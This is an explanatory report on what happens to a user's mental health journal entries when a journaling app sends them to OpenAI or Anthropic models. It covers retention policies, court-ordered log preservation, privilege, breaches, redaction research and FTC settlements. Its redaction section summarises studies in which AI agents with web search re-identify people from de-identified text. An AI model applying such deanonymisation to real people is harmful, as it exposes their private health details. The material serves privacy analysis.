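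Providers have a reason to apply the same rule to a journal about sleep and sobriety. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves stolen customer credentials, so a provider needs some way to notice when a thief starts using the journaling company's API key. It's less clear that it needs to keep the full text of every entry for 30 days to do this. A sudden run of requests about network intrusion would stand out against a month of diary entries even in a summary of topics. Neither company has published figures on how much worse its detection would be if it kept less.

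Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press report, that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, so the companies differed over how much original text they needed in addition to derived signals. Gogia considered OpenAI's design feasible but hard to verify.

In August, The Next Web noted that nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim that the system worked without staff reading anything. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper, which helps but doesn't prove that the system runs as described. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, suggests using remote attestation, a technique that lets outsiders verify what software a computer is running. The talk also lists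 unsolved difficulties, including software updates, appeals and incidents.

Moving the logs to the operator's cloud account removes a copy from the model provider, so one fewer company can leak the woman's entries. But the operator, which already has her entries, now holds some of them twice, and under OpenAI's version it must not delete the second copy early. If she deletes an entry that the system selected, an encrypted copy may remain for up to 30 days.

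The new designs also change who reads a flagged entry. Under Anthropic's ordinary rule for Covered Models, one of a small set of approved reviewers would read it, and a tamper-proof log would record the access. Under EFS, nobody at Anthropic can read it. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that customers investigate the alerts internally, so an employee of the journaling company might look up the entry instead. A hospital or bank has staff trained for this, but at a start-up the reader could be a developer, who can also see the user's name and email address.

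### What versions A and B would get

| | Version A, sold to consumers | Version B, supplied by a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard account | Up to 30 days in logs that staff may read | Not allowed for patients' data |
| OpenAI, with a retention control | Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, if OpenAI approves | Required with the business associate agreement (BAA); OpenAI normally chooses which |
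| Anthropic, older models | ZDR, if Anthropic approves | ZDR, or a HIPAA-ready account with standard retention |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | 30 days at Anthropic, or EFS if the operator is eligible | 30 days at Anthropic, in a HIPAA-ready account |

Version B doesn't always reduce the amount of text kept. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, an operator can use Fable 5.2 for patients' data through the HIPAA-ready API, which runs on standard retention. It can also have ZDR with a BAA, but not with Covered Models or in the same organisation as a HIPAA-ready account. The operator therefore has to decide whether better replies justify letting Anthropic keep a copy of each patient's journal for 30 days. Anthropic's list of arrangements covered by its BAA doesn't include EFS, so an operator that wants both would have to ask Anthropic.

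OpenAI normally chooses the arrangement for version B, so the operator may get Private Retention or Safety Retention instead of ZDR. A consumer app with ZDR could leave less user data with OpenAI than a clinic's app does.

### Can a consumer app get the same protection?

OpenAI limits its special retention settings to HIPAA data. An operator that runs both patient and consumer versions of an app therefore cannot send consumers' entries through the account it set up for patients, unless it submits that use to OpenAI in writing and signs further terms. If an account stops handling HIPAA data, the operator must tell OpenAI promptly.

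A consumer app can still get ZDR under the restriction, but it has to ask for it separately, and OpenAI may refuse. An operator that serves clinics must have a special retention setting before it sends the first patient's entry, and an established API customer can accept the BAA online. To get similar treatment for the same sentence about venlafaxine, the operator of version A needs approval through OpenAI's sales team.

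The maker of Ash says it has zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so some consumer apps may be able to get them. Users have to trust such statements because a test on the phone can't show the operator's retention setting.

Anthropic's temporary offer of ZDR on Covered Models is harder for version A to use because Anthropic limits it to eligible customers' "own internal business applications". It's hard to call a journal sold to the public internal. A tool that helps the operator's own staff answer support emails would fit much better.

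Version B isn't internal in that sense either, since patients use it. But Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude extend the offer to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. That route may be open to version B, because a clinic is a business customer, but not to version A, whose customer is a woman with a subscription. Both routes are temporary, and Anthropic may change or withdraw the offer.

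EFS is meant to replace it, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't confine EFS to internal applications, so version A has a better chance. But on *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where companies request access, Anthropic warns that applying doesn't guarantee it. The customers Anthropic names as helping design EFS are mostly large companies such as banks, card networks and software firms. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the operator pays its cloud company for storage and has to manage access and handle alerts. A small wellbeing start-up may find it simpler to use an older Claude model with ZDR, if Anthropic approves it, and accept somewhat weaker replies.

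A consumer app can therefore limit storage as much as a clinic's supplier does, and sometimes more, but only with the provider's permission. Even then, its users' data isn't covered by the legal duties that HIPAA attaches to the supplier's copies. The permission can also lapse. OpenAI must give the operator written notice before it makes a model ineligible for ZDR, but it has no account for the woman and can't contact her, so she would learn of the change only if the operator told her.

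## When courts, police or attackers reach the logs

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to delete prompts unless they are legally required to keep them. For several months in 2025, a copyright lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep messages that people had deleted and text that apps had sent through its API.

### The order to keep everything

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of articles. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's past replies as evidence, since some might reproduce their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting those replies. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

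On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang declined to reconsider a few days later, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in force, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

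Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, listed the customers affected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a later order to hand over a sample of conversations. The last column of the table covers that order.

| Customer | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted text? | Could the text be in the sample? |
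|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later called Business | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | Yes | No |
| API with ZDR | No, because OpenAI stored nothing | No |

If version A of the journal, the one sold to American consumers, had used an ordinary API account that spring, OpenAI would normally have deleted an entry sent on 20 April from its logs by 20 May. But the order would have required OpenAI to keep it, even if the woman had deleted it from the app. She would have learned this only from the operator or the news.

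Version B's patients would have been better protected, because OpenAI then required zero data retention (ZDR) for their data, and a correctly configured app left no entries to preserve. OpenAI no longer always requires ZDR, so a similar order today could reach some patients' entries.

The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, along with future logs from certain accounts listed in an appendix (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. That exclusion is less clear for an API than for ChatGPT, because an API request comes from the operator's server. Version C's user is in Germany, but the server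 may be in Virginia.

Lightcap wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI would store the remaining data from April to September securely, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. He gave no date for deleting it.

### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers wanted OpenAI to keep its logs and also to hand them over, which is more intrusive. They asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for conversations relevant to the case.

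On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details. She found that this step and an existing court order restricting use of the evidence would protect users adequately. She also noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of five million records in a separate copyright case.

Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the proposed search and the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy. The logs went to the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants, not to their newsrooms. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company complied, under controls meant to prevent anyone from copying irrelevant conversations.

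Removing the identifying details caused another dispute. According to the publishers' July 2026 request for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI first delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. She instructed the two sides to agree on how to de-identify them, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

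In their July request, the News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs and of deleting billions of conversations. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed "virtually all of its API logs" after the lawsuit began and kept deleting some ChatGPT logs after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell jurors about the deletions. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

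The request still appears to be pending. At the start of November, the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The publishers want the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting data, including data it had promised users it would delete. If they win, other providers will have a reason to stop deleting data as soon as they are sued. An app operator is safest if the provider never stored the text. Even an operator with zero data retention (ZDR) could have had saved threads that the order covered.

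### Subpoenas and warrants

Nobody in the copyright case was looking for a particular user. Someone who wanted this woman's journal would probably first try to get it from her or the app's operator.

Suppose she and Ben separate and dispute custody of a child. Ben's lawyer can ask her for the entries, because each side in a lawsuit generally has to hand over relevant documents it controls. The lawyer can also send the operator a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. Federal rules require lawyers to notify the other side before serving a subpoena for documents, and many states have similar rules, so she would normally have a chance to object.

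The operator may be able to refuse a civil subpoena for users' entries. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. It is unsettled whether the Act protects a journal that sends entries to a language model. Storage and processing services are covered only if they are not authorised to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. An operator that analyses entries to improve its product would therefore have a weaker claim, and so might a model provider that reviews logs to enforce its own policies.

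Police can get a warrant by showing a judge probable cause. The Act doesn't require police with a warrant to notify the customer, and a judge can forbid the company to tell her. She might learn of the search only when prosecutors use what police found.

A warrant served on OpenAI, the model provider, is less convenient for police because OpenAI doesn't know her name. But if the operator attaches a safety identifier to each request, police could get that identifier from the operator and ask OpenAI for the matching logs. OpenAI would normally send any notice to the operator, its customer, which would then have to decide whether it could tell her. If the operator keeps the safety logs in its own cloud storage, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer designs allow, police would have to get them from the operator or its cloud company.

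HIPAA doesn't stop any of this in version B. It lets a clinic comply with a court order or warrant, but the clinic may disclose only what the document authorises. If a lawyer issues a subpoena without a court order, the clinic needs assurance that somebody has tried to notify the patient or to obtain an order protecting the records. If an addiction programme holds the records, anyone who wants to use them against the patient generally needs her consent or a special court order.

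In version C, the EU's standard contractual clauses require an American recipient to notify the European sender and, where possible, the person concerned of a government demand for the data. If American law forbids the notice, the recipient must try to get the ban waived.

### Why the therapist's privilege rarely applies

Even a valid subpoena can't force anyone to disclose a privileged communication. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, had shot a man dead. His family sued her and demanded the notes of her counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker. The Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapy privilege, holding that federal courts can't compel disclosure of confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient in the course of diagnosis or treatment.

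The judges refused to let trial courts weigh the privilege against the need for evidence in each case. A patient deciding whether to speak openly can't predict how a judge will strike that balance years later.

That reasoning seems to apply to a woman writing about a relapse at midnight, since she may also hold back if she expects a court to read it. But the privilege depends on who receives the words, and version A has no licensed therapist. Showing the entries to Dr Hale afterwards probably wouldn't help, because they already existed. What she tells Dr Hale about them in a session could be privileged, provided Dr Hale is treating her in the role of psychotherapist.

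The leading ruling on AI conversations, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), concerns legal privilege. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Judge Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered the documents.

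Claude isn't a lawyer, and Judge Rakoff adopted a legal scholar's view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". If other courts agree, the psychotherapist privilege recognised in *Jaffee* wouldn't cover conversations with a chatbot either. Rakoff also found that the conversations weren't confidential, because the privacy policy for Claude's users allowed Anthropic to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

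This second reason is weaker for an app built on the API, because Anthropic may not train on API customers' content without permission. But the woman accepted the app's policy, not Anthropic's contract, and some apps reserve the right to train on what users write. A court might also quote Stein's January order, which Rakoff cites for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed and that the company ordinarily retains. She chose to disclose her entry to the journal app, but it's harder to say she chose to disclose it to a model provider she had never heard of.

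The opinion leaves open an argument for privilege in version B. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might have counted as their agent. Similarly, if Dr Hale assigns the journal as part of therapy and reads the entries, the clinic can argue that the app carries a communication between patient and therapist. A draft federal rule that the Supreme Court discussed in *Jaffee* would have protected communications passing through people "reasonably necessary" to transmit them. But a model that writes its own replies does more than transmit, so the clinic's argument is plausible but untested.

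AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where another court protected material a litigant had prepared with AI. That protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary diary.

### When attackers get in

The worst known theft of therapy records happened at Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy centres. In 2018 and 2019, intruders reached its poorly secured patient database, which held records on about 33,000 people, including therapists' notes on their sessions. In October 2020, a blackmailer demanded 40 bitcoin from the company, then worth about €450,000, and began publishing patients' records in batches. When the company didn't pay, he emailed patients and demanded €200 each, rising to €500 if they delayed.

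Vastaamo held the data and had a duty to tell its patients about the breach. The Finnish data protection authority found that the company should have reported the breach in March 2019, about 19 months before most patients heard about it. The authority fined Vastaamo €608,000, but the company had already gone bankrupt. In 2024, a court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to more than six years in prison for crimes connected to the breach.

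In the journaling app, the operator's database is the nearest equivalent, because it holds years of entries next to names and email addresses. A thief who copied a model provider's 30-day logs would get less history on each person and often no name, but could get text from many apps at once.

An incident in November 2025 exposed much less. Mixpanel, an analytics company, discovered on 9 November that an attacker had exported data about visitors to OpenAI's website for API customers. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included:

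- the name and email address on the account
- an approximate location (city, state and country), based on the browser
- the operating system and browser
- referring websites
- organisation or user IDs

The attacker didn't get prompts, replies, API usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI clarified in December that the incident also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API site.

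Mixpanel held the data. OpenAI notified the affected organisations, administrators and users directly and stopped using Mixpanel. The woman wouldn't have received a notice, because her entries weren't involved. But OpenAI warned that attackers could use the details for phishing, and she was indirectly at risk if a developer was tricked into revealing a login, which might expose conversations that the operator had saved at OpenAI.

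An operator can also expose conversations by mistake. Early in 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that relays questions to outside models, had misconfigured its database on Google's Firebase service. A security researcher could access about 300 million messages, some of them about suicide. The app's maker, Codeway, controlled the database, so any duty to tell users fell on Codeway rather than on the model providers. After such an exposure, the operator has to check its access records to see whether anyone besides the researcher copied the messages, and if it kept no such records, it can't tell users whether anyone else read them.

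## Redaction, de-identification and models that run on the device

An app operator can strip identifying details from an entry before sending it to the model provider, or run the model somewhere the provider can't see. Either step can reduce the risk to the user, because a company can't leak information it never received or hand it to a court. Whether it also reduces the operator's legal duties depends on how much readable text still reaches another company.

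### Redacting the entry in stages

Suppose the operator's software redacts the woman's new entry and her stored profile before sending them.

| What the software removes | What the model receives | What the reply loses |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | 34, nurse on night shifts, stopped drinking in March, lives with [partner]. Relapsed on Saturday. [Doctor] switched me from sertraline to venlafaxine the week before. Haven't told [partner]. | Very little |
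| Dates and places too | 34, nurse on night shifts, stopped drinking, lives with [partner]. Relapsed. [Doctor] switched me from sertraline to venlafaxine. Haven't told [partner]. | The months of sobriety, and the fact that the relapse came soon after the new drug |
| Distinctive life events too | Lives with [partner]. Had a setback. [Doctor] changed my medication. Haven't told [partner]. | The drinking, the drugs and the night shifts |

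Removing names barely affects the reply, because the operator's server can store what each placeholder stands for and put "Ben" back in. But a colleague could still recognise a 34-year-old night nurse who gave up drinking in March. After the last stage of redaction, a stranger could do little with this entry, but the text sent to the model no longer mentions her drinking, so the model can't suggest that she tell her doctor about it.

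*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in a similar arrangement, where software redacts text locally before a cloud model answers questions about it. With placeholders, the model got none of the exact values right. With broader categories such as age bands, it scored about 3%. This is a demanding test of redaction, since a sympathetic reply rarely needs someone's exact age.

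Ben might recognise her from even the shortest version, because people who know her are more likely to identify her than strangers are. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, a review of research practice, warns that people who know a speaker may recognise a manner of speaking that a researcher wouldn't think to remove.

### HIPAA's two routes

In version B, where a clinic supplies the app, the operator could send user disclosures to a model provider without a business associate agreement (BAA) if redaction de-identified them under section 164.514 of the HIPAA regulations. They would then no longer be protected health information (PHI). The operator would still need its BAA with the clinic, and HHS allows a business associate to de-identify PHI only if that agreement authorises it.

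One route, called Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or her relatives, employer or household. They include names, email addresses, most places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The clinic or operator must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify her.

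Safe Harbor requires removing "Ben" from her entry because he lives with her, but HHS doesn't explicitly require removing a doctor's name. "March" also has to go, while her age, her occupation and both drugs can normally stay. A weekday can reveal the date, because the provider knows when the prompt arrived and can work out which Saturday she means.

The safety identifier that OpenAI recommends attaching to each request could also undo the redaction. HHS counts a code made by hashing without a secret key as an identifier, because the recipient may be able to reverse it. An operator that hashes a user's email address without a key would therefore fail Safe Harbor. A random code is safer, but HIPAA allows such codes only so that the sender can re-identify the record later, and tracing misuse is arguably a different purpose.

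HHS applies the same list of identifiers to free text as to labelled database fields. It also warns that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may give enough context to identify the patient. In one of its examples, removing the listed identifiers isn't enough because the record still describes the patient as a former president of the state university.

But "actual knowledge" is a narrow test. HHS defines it as clear and direct knowledge, and merely knowing about re-identification studies doesn't count. If nobody at the operator reads the entries, the operator may never have that knowledge, even when an entry describes an accident on the user's ward that made the local news. The condition therefore gives little protection when software alone does the redacting.

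The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical expertise must find and document that the risk of the expected recipient identifying the user is very small, even with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and public data change.

Expert determination works best on a fixed dataset, where an expert can count how many people share an age, sex and postcode. A journal has no such columns and the user adds to it every night, so the expert would have to assess the redaction software and any identifying details it might miss. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found no published method for applying expert determination prompt by prompt.

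They also simulated how details that Safe Harbor allows add up over a conversation. They sampled 5,000 of 133,262 synthetic patients and disclosed up to 11 facts about each, such as age decade, marital status, main diagnosis and main drug. After every fact, they counted how many patients in the full set still matched. For 79.9% of the sample, the count eventually fell below five, typically after seven facts. When the rarest facts came first, it typically took four.

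A match in this simulation doesn't identify anyone by name. An attacker would still need a database to search, and a larger population would contain more people who match. But a journal may reveal far more than 11 facts, and the app sends many of them in a single prompt.

### How much automatic redaction misses

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared redaction tools on hospital nursing notes containing 889 realistic fake identifiers. The most thorough combination of tools, which included a language model running on a single workstation, missed ten, but about 46% of the passages it removed weren't identifiers according to the answer key. A more selective combination found 96.5% of the identifiers and removed much less ordinary text.

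OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, found only 33% of the identifiers in those notes at its default settings. It found 70% in short synthetic clinical queries, still too few for an operator to rely on it without testing. The comparison favours Burkin's own tool because Burkin adjusted it using other notes from the same collection but did not adjust the competing tools.

Real notes have local quirks that fake identifiers may not capture. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested de-identification on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, containing 5,322 marked identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of them, against 76% and 80% for two purpose-built tools. Claude often missed the hospital's own abbreviations and building names. When prompted to look for such details, it caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers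 it had missed.

The models also redacted 414 apparent identifiers that the human annotators hadn't marked. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed them all, so the human annotations used to calculate such error rates can also miss identifiers.

Even a 96% success rate is low for a journal that often mentions people and places. If the software caught each identifier independently at that rate, it would have about a 13% chance of catching all of 50 (0.96 to the power of 50). This is a rough estimate because errors tend to cluster. Locations may be especially hard to catch. In *SHIELD* (2026), a test on 1,381 clinical notes, the best models found 90% of identifiers on average across categories, but no model found more than 66% of locations.

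Diary entries written to a chatbot are more conversational than a nurse's notes, and *DialogPII* (2026) cautions that redaction methods designed for documents don't transfer easily to conversation. Redaction can also damage the content. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) reviewed language models used for redaction and found cases where they had changed clinically relevant facts.

An operator that uses a cloud model to redact entries sends the unredacted text to another company. Palacios and colleagues ran their models through Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement (BAA) because the notes were still identifiable.

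### Naming people from redacted text

Removing every listed identifier may not prevent re-identification. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews about people's work from public information about real individuals, so they knew the correct name for each. They removed direct identifiers, then asked AI agents with web search to identify the speakers. The five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the speakers.

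Wen and Li tested further defences on 143 interviews in which at least one agent had identified the speaker. They masked names and other listed details with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used to de-identify therapy transcripts. In 85.3% of the interviews, at least one of 12 model configurations still identified the speaker. Average accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, because the clues were often ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a time span.

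Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy to 34.2%, but some agents noticed contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. Blocking web search wouldn't solve the problem either, because three open models named 15% to 28% of the speakers in the full set from what they had learned in training.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a private individual. Everyone in the set had posted publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, whereas a nurse who has never written publicly about her drinking leaves less to match. The same caution applies to attacks on real interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names, because scientists publish their work under their own names. According to Wen and Li, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) matched six of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research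 projects to named people, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified nine of 33 scientists.

Psychiatric histories are similar to a user's journal entries. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) took 90 published case narratives and scored how close in meaning each anonymised version was to the original, where 1 is identical. Masking identifiers left an average similarity of 0.902 because the life events were still there. The paper's own method rewrites those events while trying to preserve the illness and its course, which lowered the score to 0.718. It also made the correct diagnosis somewhat harder to recover, with accuracy on the paper's scale falling from 0.665 for the originals to 0.567.

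Researchers studying a thousand patients might accept that loss, but a journaling app has to answer one person about her own life. If the software replaced Ben with a sister and the hospital with a restaurant, the model would give her advice about the wrong situation.

An operator can send less data without redaction, de-identification or an on-device model by leaving out old entries that the reply doesn't need. This helps it comply with HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule and the similar European principle of data minimisation, but the text it still sends is health data about the user.

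### Keeping readable text from the model provider

The operator could instead send the full entry to a model that the usual provider doesn't run, or protect the text from the company whose machines run the model.

| Where the model runs | Who still receives readable text | Which duty falls away | Which duties stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her phone | No company, if the app also keeps entries only there | The contract with a model provider | Truthful privacy claims and a secure app |
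| On the operator's servers | The operator, and possibly its cloud host | The contract with a model provider | Contracts with the clinic and cloud host, consent in Europe, breach notices |
| In confidential computing at an outside host | The protected software, but not the host's staff if it works as promised | Some breach notices, if a thief gets only encrypted data | A BAA with the host in version B, and usually a processor contract in version C |

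A model that runs on the phone has to fit in the phone's memory. Burkin's redaction model takes up 17.9 GB of memory, more than most phones have, so an app would need a smaller model and would probably give weaker replies. A small model could still redact entries before they leave the phone.

If the app keeps everything on the phone, version B's operator probably isn't a business associate for the entries, because it never handles them for the clinic. The operator becomes one if it passes the entries to Dr Hale. Version C's operator can argue that it doesn't process the entries, but that argument might fail because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a company can share responsibility as a controller without having access to the data.

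Even when the model runs on the phone, a cloud backup or a crash report can copy a user's entries off it. The user may also have to produce the entries in a lawsuit, and police with a warrant can search the phone.

An operator can download an open model and run it on its own servers. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* used a small Llama model to rate therapy transcripts on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Serving thousands of users takes many more machines, which a start-up would usually rent from a cloud company. The operator then needs a BAA with that company in version B and a processor contract with it in version C, even though the model is open.

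Self-hosting removes the provider's abuse-monitoring log and the European dispute over who controls it, but it doesn't make the entries less identifiable. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that anyone who can open any logs the operator keeps can still try to identify the people in them. The operator also takes on the work of securing the model and detecting misuse.

**Confidential computing** uses processors that can encrypt a program's memory and keep the keys inside the chip, so the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending an entry, the phone or the operator's server uses remote attestation to check the machine's software, then encrypts the entry so that only that software can decrypt it. The model processes the text inside the protected memory and sends back an encrypted reply.

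Attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is harmless. Somebody still has to inspect the code, because a program that writes prompts to an ordinary log would defeat the protection. The hardware can fail too, and researchers have extracted secrets from such systems, in some cases by tampering with the machine. If the entry passes through the operator's server in readable form, the operator keeps all its duties.

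Even with the encryption, version B's operator needs a BAA with the host, because HHS's cloud guidance also covers hosts that have no key. The encryption helps if the data is stolen. HIPAA requires breach notices only for "unsecured" PHI, so the theft of properly encrypted data without the keys doesn't trigger them. The GDPR has a similar exception to the duty to tell users.

In version C, the host could cite the Banco Popular ruling to argue that data it can't read aren't personal data in its hands. The host has a better case than a model provider that reads the entries, but the operator still owes her the same duties.

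## Federal Trade Commission enforcement against health apps

HIPAA and the GDPR don't apply to version A, because its operator sells the journal directly to consumers in the United States, but the operator must still tell those consumers the truth. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 applies to almost any business that sells to the public, though it doesn't mention health. Only the FTC can enforce it, so the woman can complain to the agency but can't sue under Section 5 herself.

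### Deception and unfairness

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead them. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's commentary *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks*, the agency considers the "net impression" of what a company tells people, not each sentence in isolation. If version A's home page promises that "only you can read your journal", a mention of "AI partners" deep in the privacy policy may not stop that promise from being deceptive.

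Even without a misleading statement, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Users can't avoid a disclosure they don't know about, so the dispute is usually about how much the disclosure harmed them and what they got in return.

The FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency also can't obtain refunds under Section 13(b), the provision it often uses to sue in federal court. To collect money, the FTC therefore looks for a more specific law that the same conduct violated. In health cases this has often been the Health Breach Notification Rule (HBNR) or the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which regulates subscriptions that renew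 automatically. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement.

### Six settlements

From 2021 to 2024, the FTC accused six health apps and services of sharing data they had promised to protect. All six settled, so no court ruled on the allegations in the table.

| Company | Promise | Data sent | Recipients | Legal claims | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flo (2021), period tracker | To keep details of cycles and pregnancies private | App events, such as a user entering a week of pregnancy | Facebook, Google, AppsFlyer, Flurry | Deception | None |
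| GoodRx (2023), drug discounts and telehealth | Never to share health information with advertisers | Users' drugs and conditions | Facebook, Google, Criteo, Branch, Twilio | Deception, unfairness, HBNR | $1.5 million penalty |
| BetterHelp (2023), online therapy | To keep questionnaire answers between the user and the counsellor | Email and IP addresses, and whether the user had been in therapy before | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo, Pinterest | Deception, unfairness | $7.8 million for customers |
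| Premom (2023), fertility tracker | Not to share health data without consent | Fertility and pregnancy events, device identifiers, location | Google, AppsFlyer, two Chinese analytics companies | Deception, unfairness, HBNR | $100,000 penalty, and $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC |
| Cerebral (2024), online mental health care | "Safe, secure, and discreet" care | Contact details and medical histories, among other data on nearly 3.2 million people | LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok | Deception, unfairness, ROSCA, a law on addiction treatment services | Over $7 million |
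| Monument (2024), online alcohol treatment | "100% confidential" | Events such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy", with email addresses | Meta, Google and others | Deception, unfairness, the same addiction law | $2.5 million penalty, suspended because Monument couldn't pay |

Flo's recipients included analytics companies, which tell an app's developer how people use it. A developer might think of this as receiving a service, not as giving data away. The FTC objected that Flo had accepted standard terms that let some recipients also use the data for their own purposes. Facebook's terms prohibited developers from sending health information, but Flo sent it anyway. The same data later led to a wiretap suit and a 2025 jury verdict against Meta. An operator that accepts a model provider's standard terms without reading them could repeat Flo's mistake, although those terms are now much stricter about what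 the provider may do.

BetterHelp's promise to keep users' answers between them and their counsellor is the most useful one for an AI journaling app. Sending those answers to a language model provider would also have broken the promise, even if the provider had no interest in advertising.

The Monument case is close to the woman's situation. Someone who learns that the holder of an email address has paid for weekly therapy at an alcohol treatment service can infer that the person is seeking help with drinking, without reading anything they wrote.

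Besides requiring honest notices, the later orders banned GoodRx, BetterHelp, Cerebral and Monument from sharing health data for most or all advertising. In *A view from DC*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan concludes that a company should usually get explicit, informed consent before it sends an advertising platform anything that suggests a health condition.

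New FTC privacy cases under Section 5 have become rarer. Zweifel-Keegan counts only one in the 18 months after the agency's leadership changed in January 2025. The two remaining commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, had promised to concentrate on specific laws, such as the one protecting children's data.

### The case against Hims & Hers

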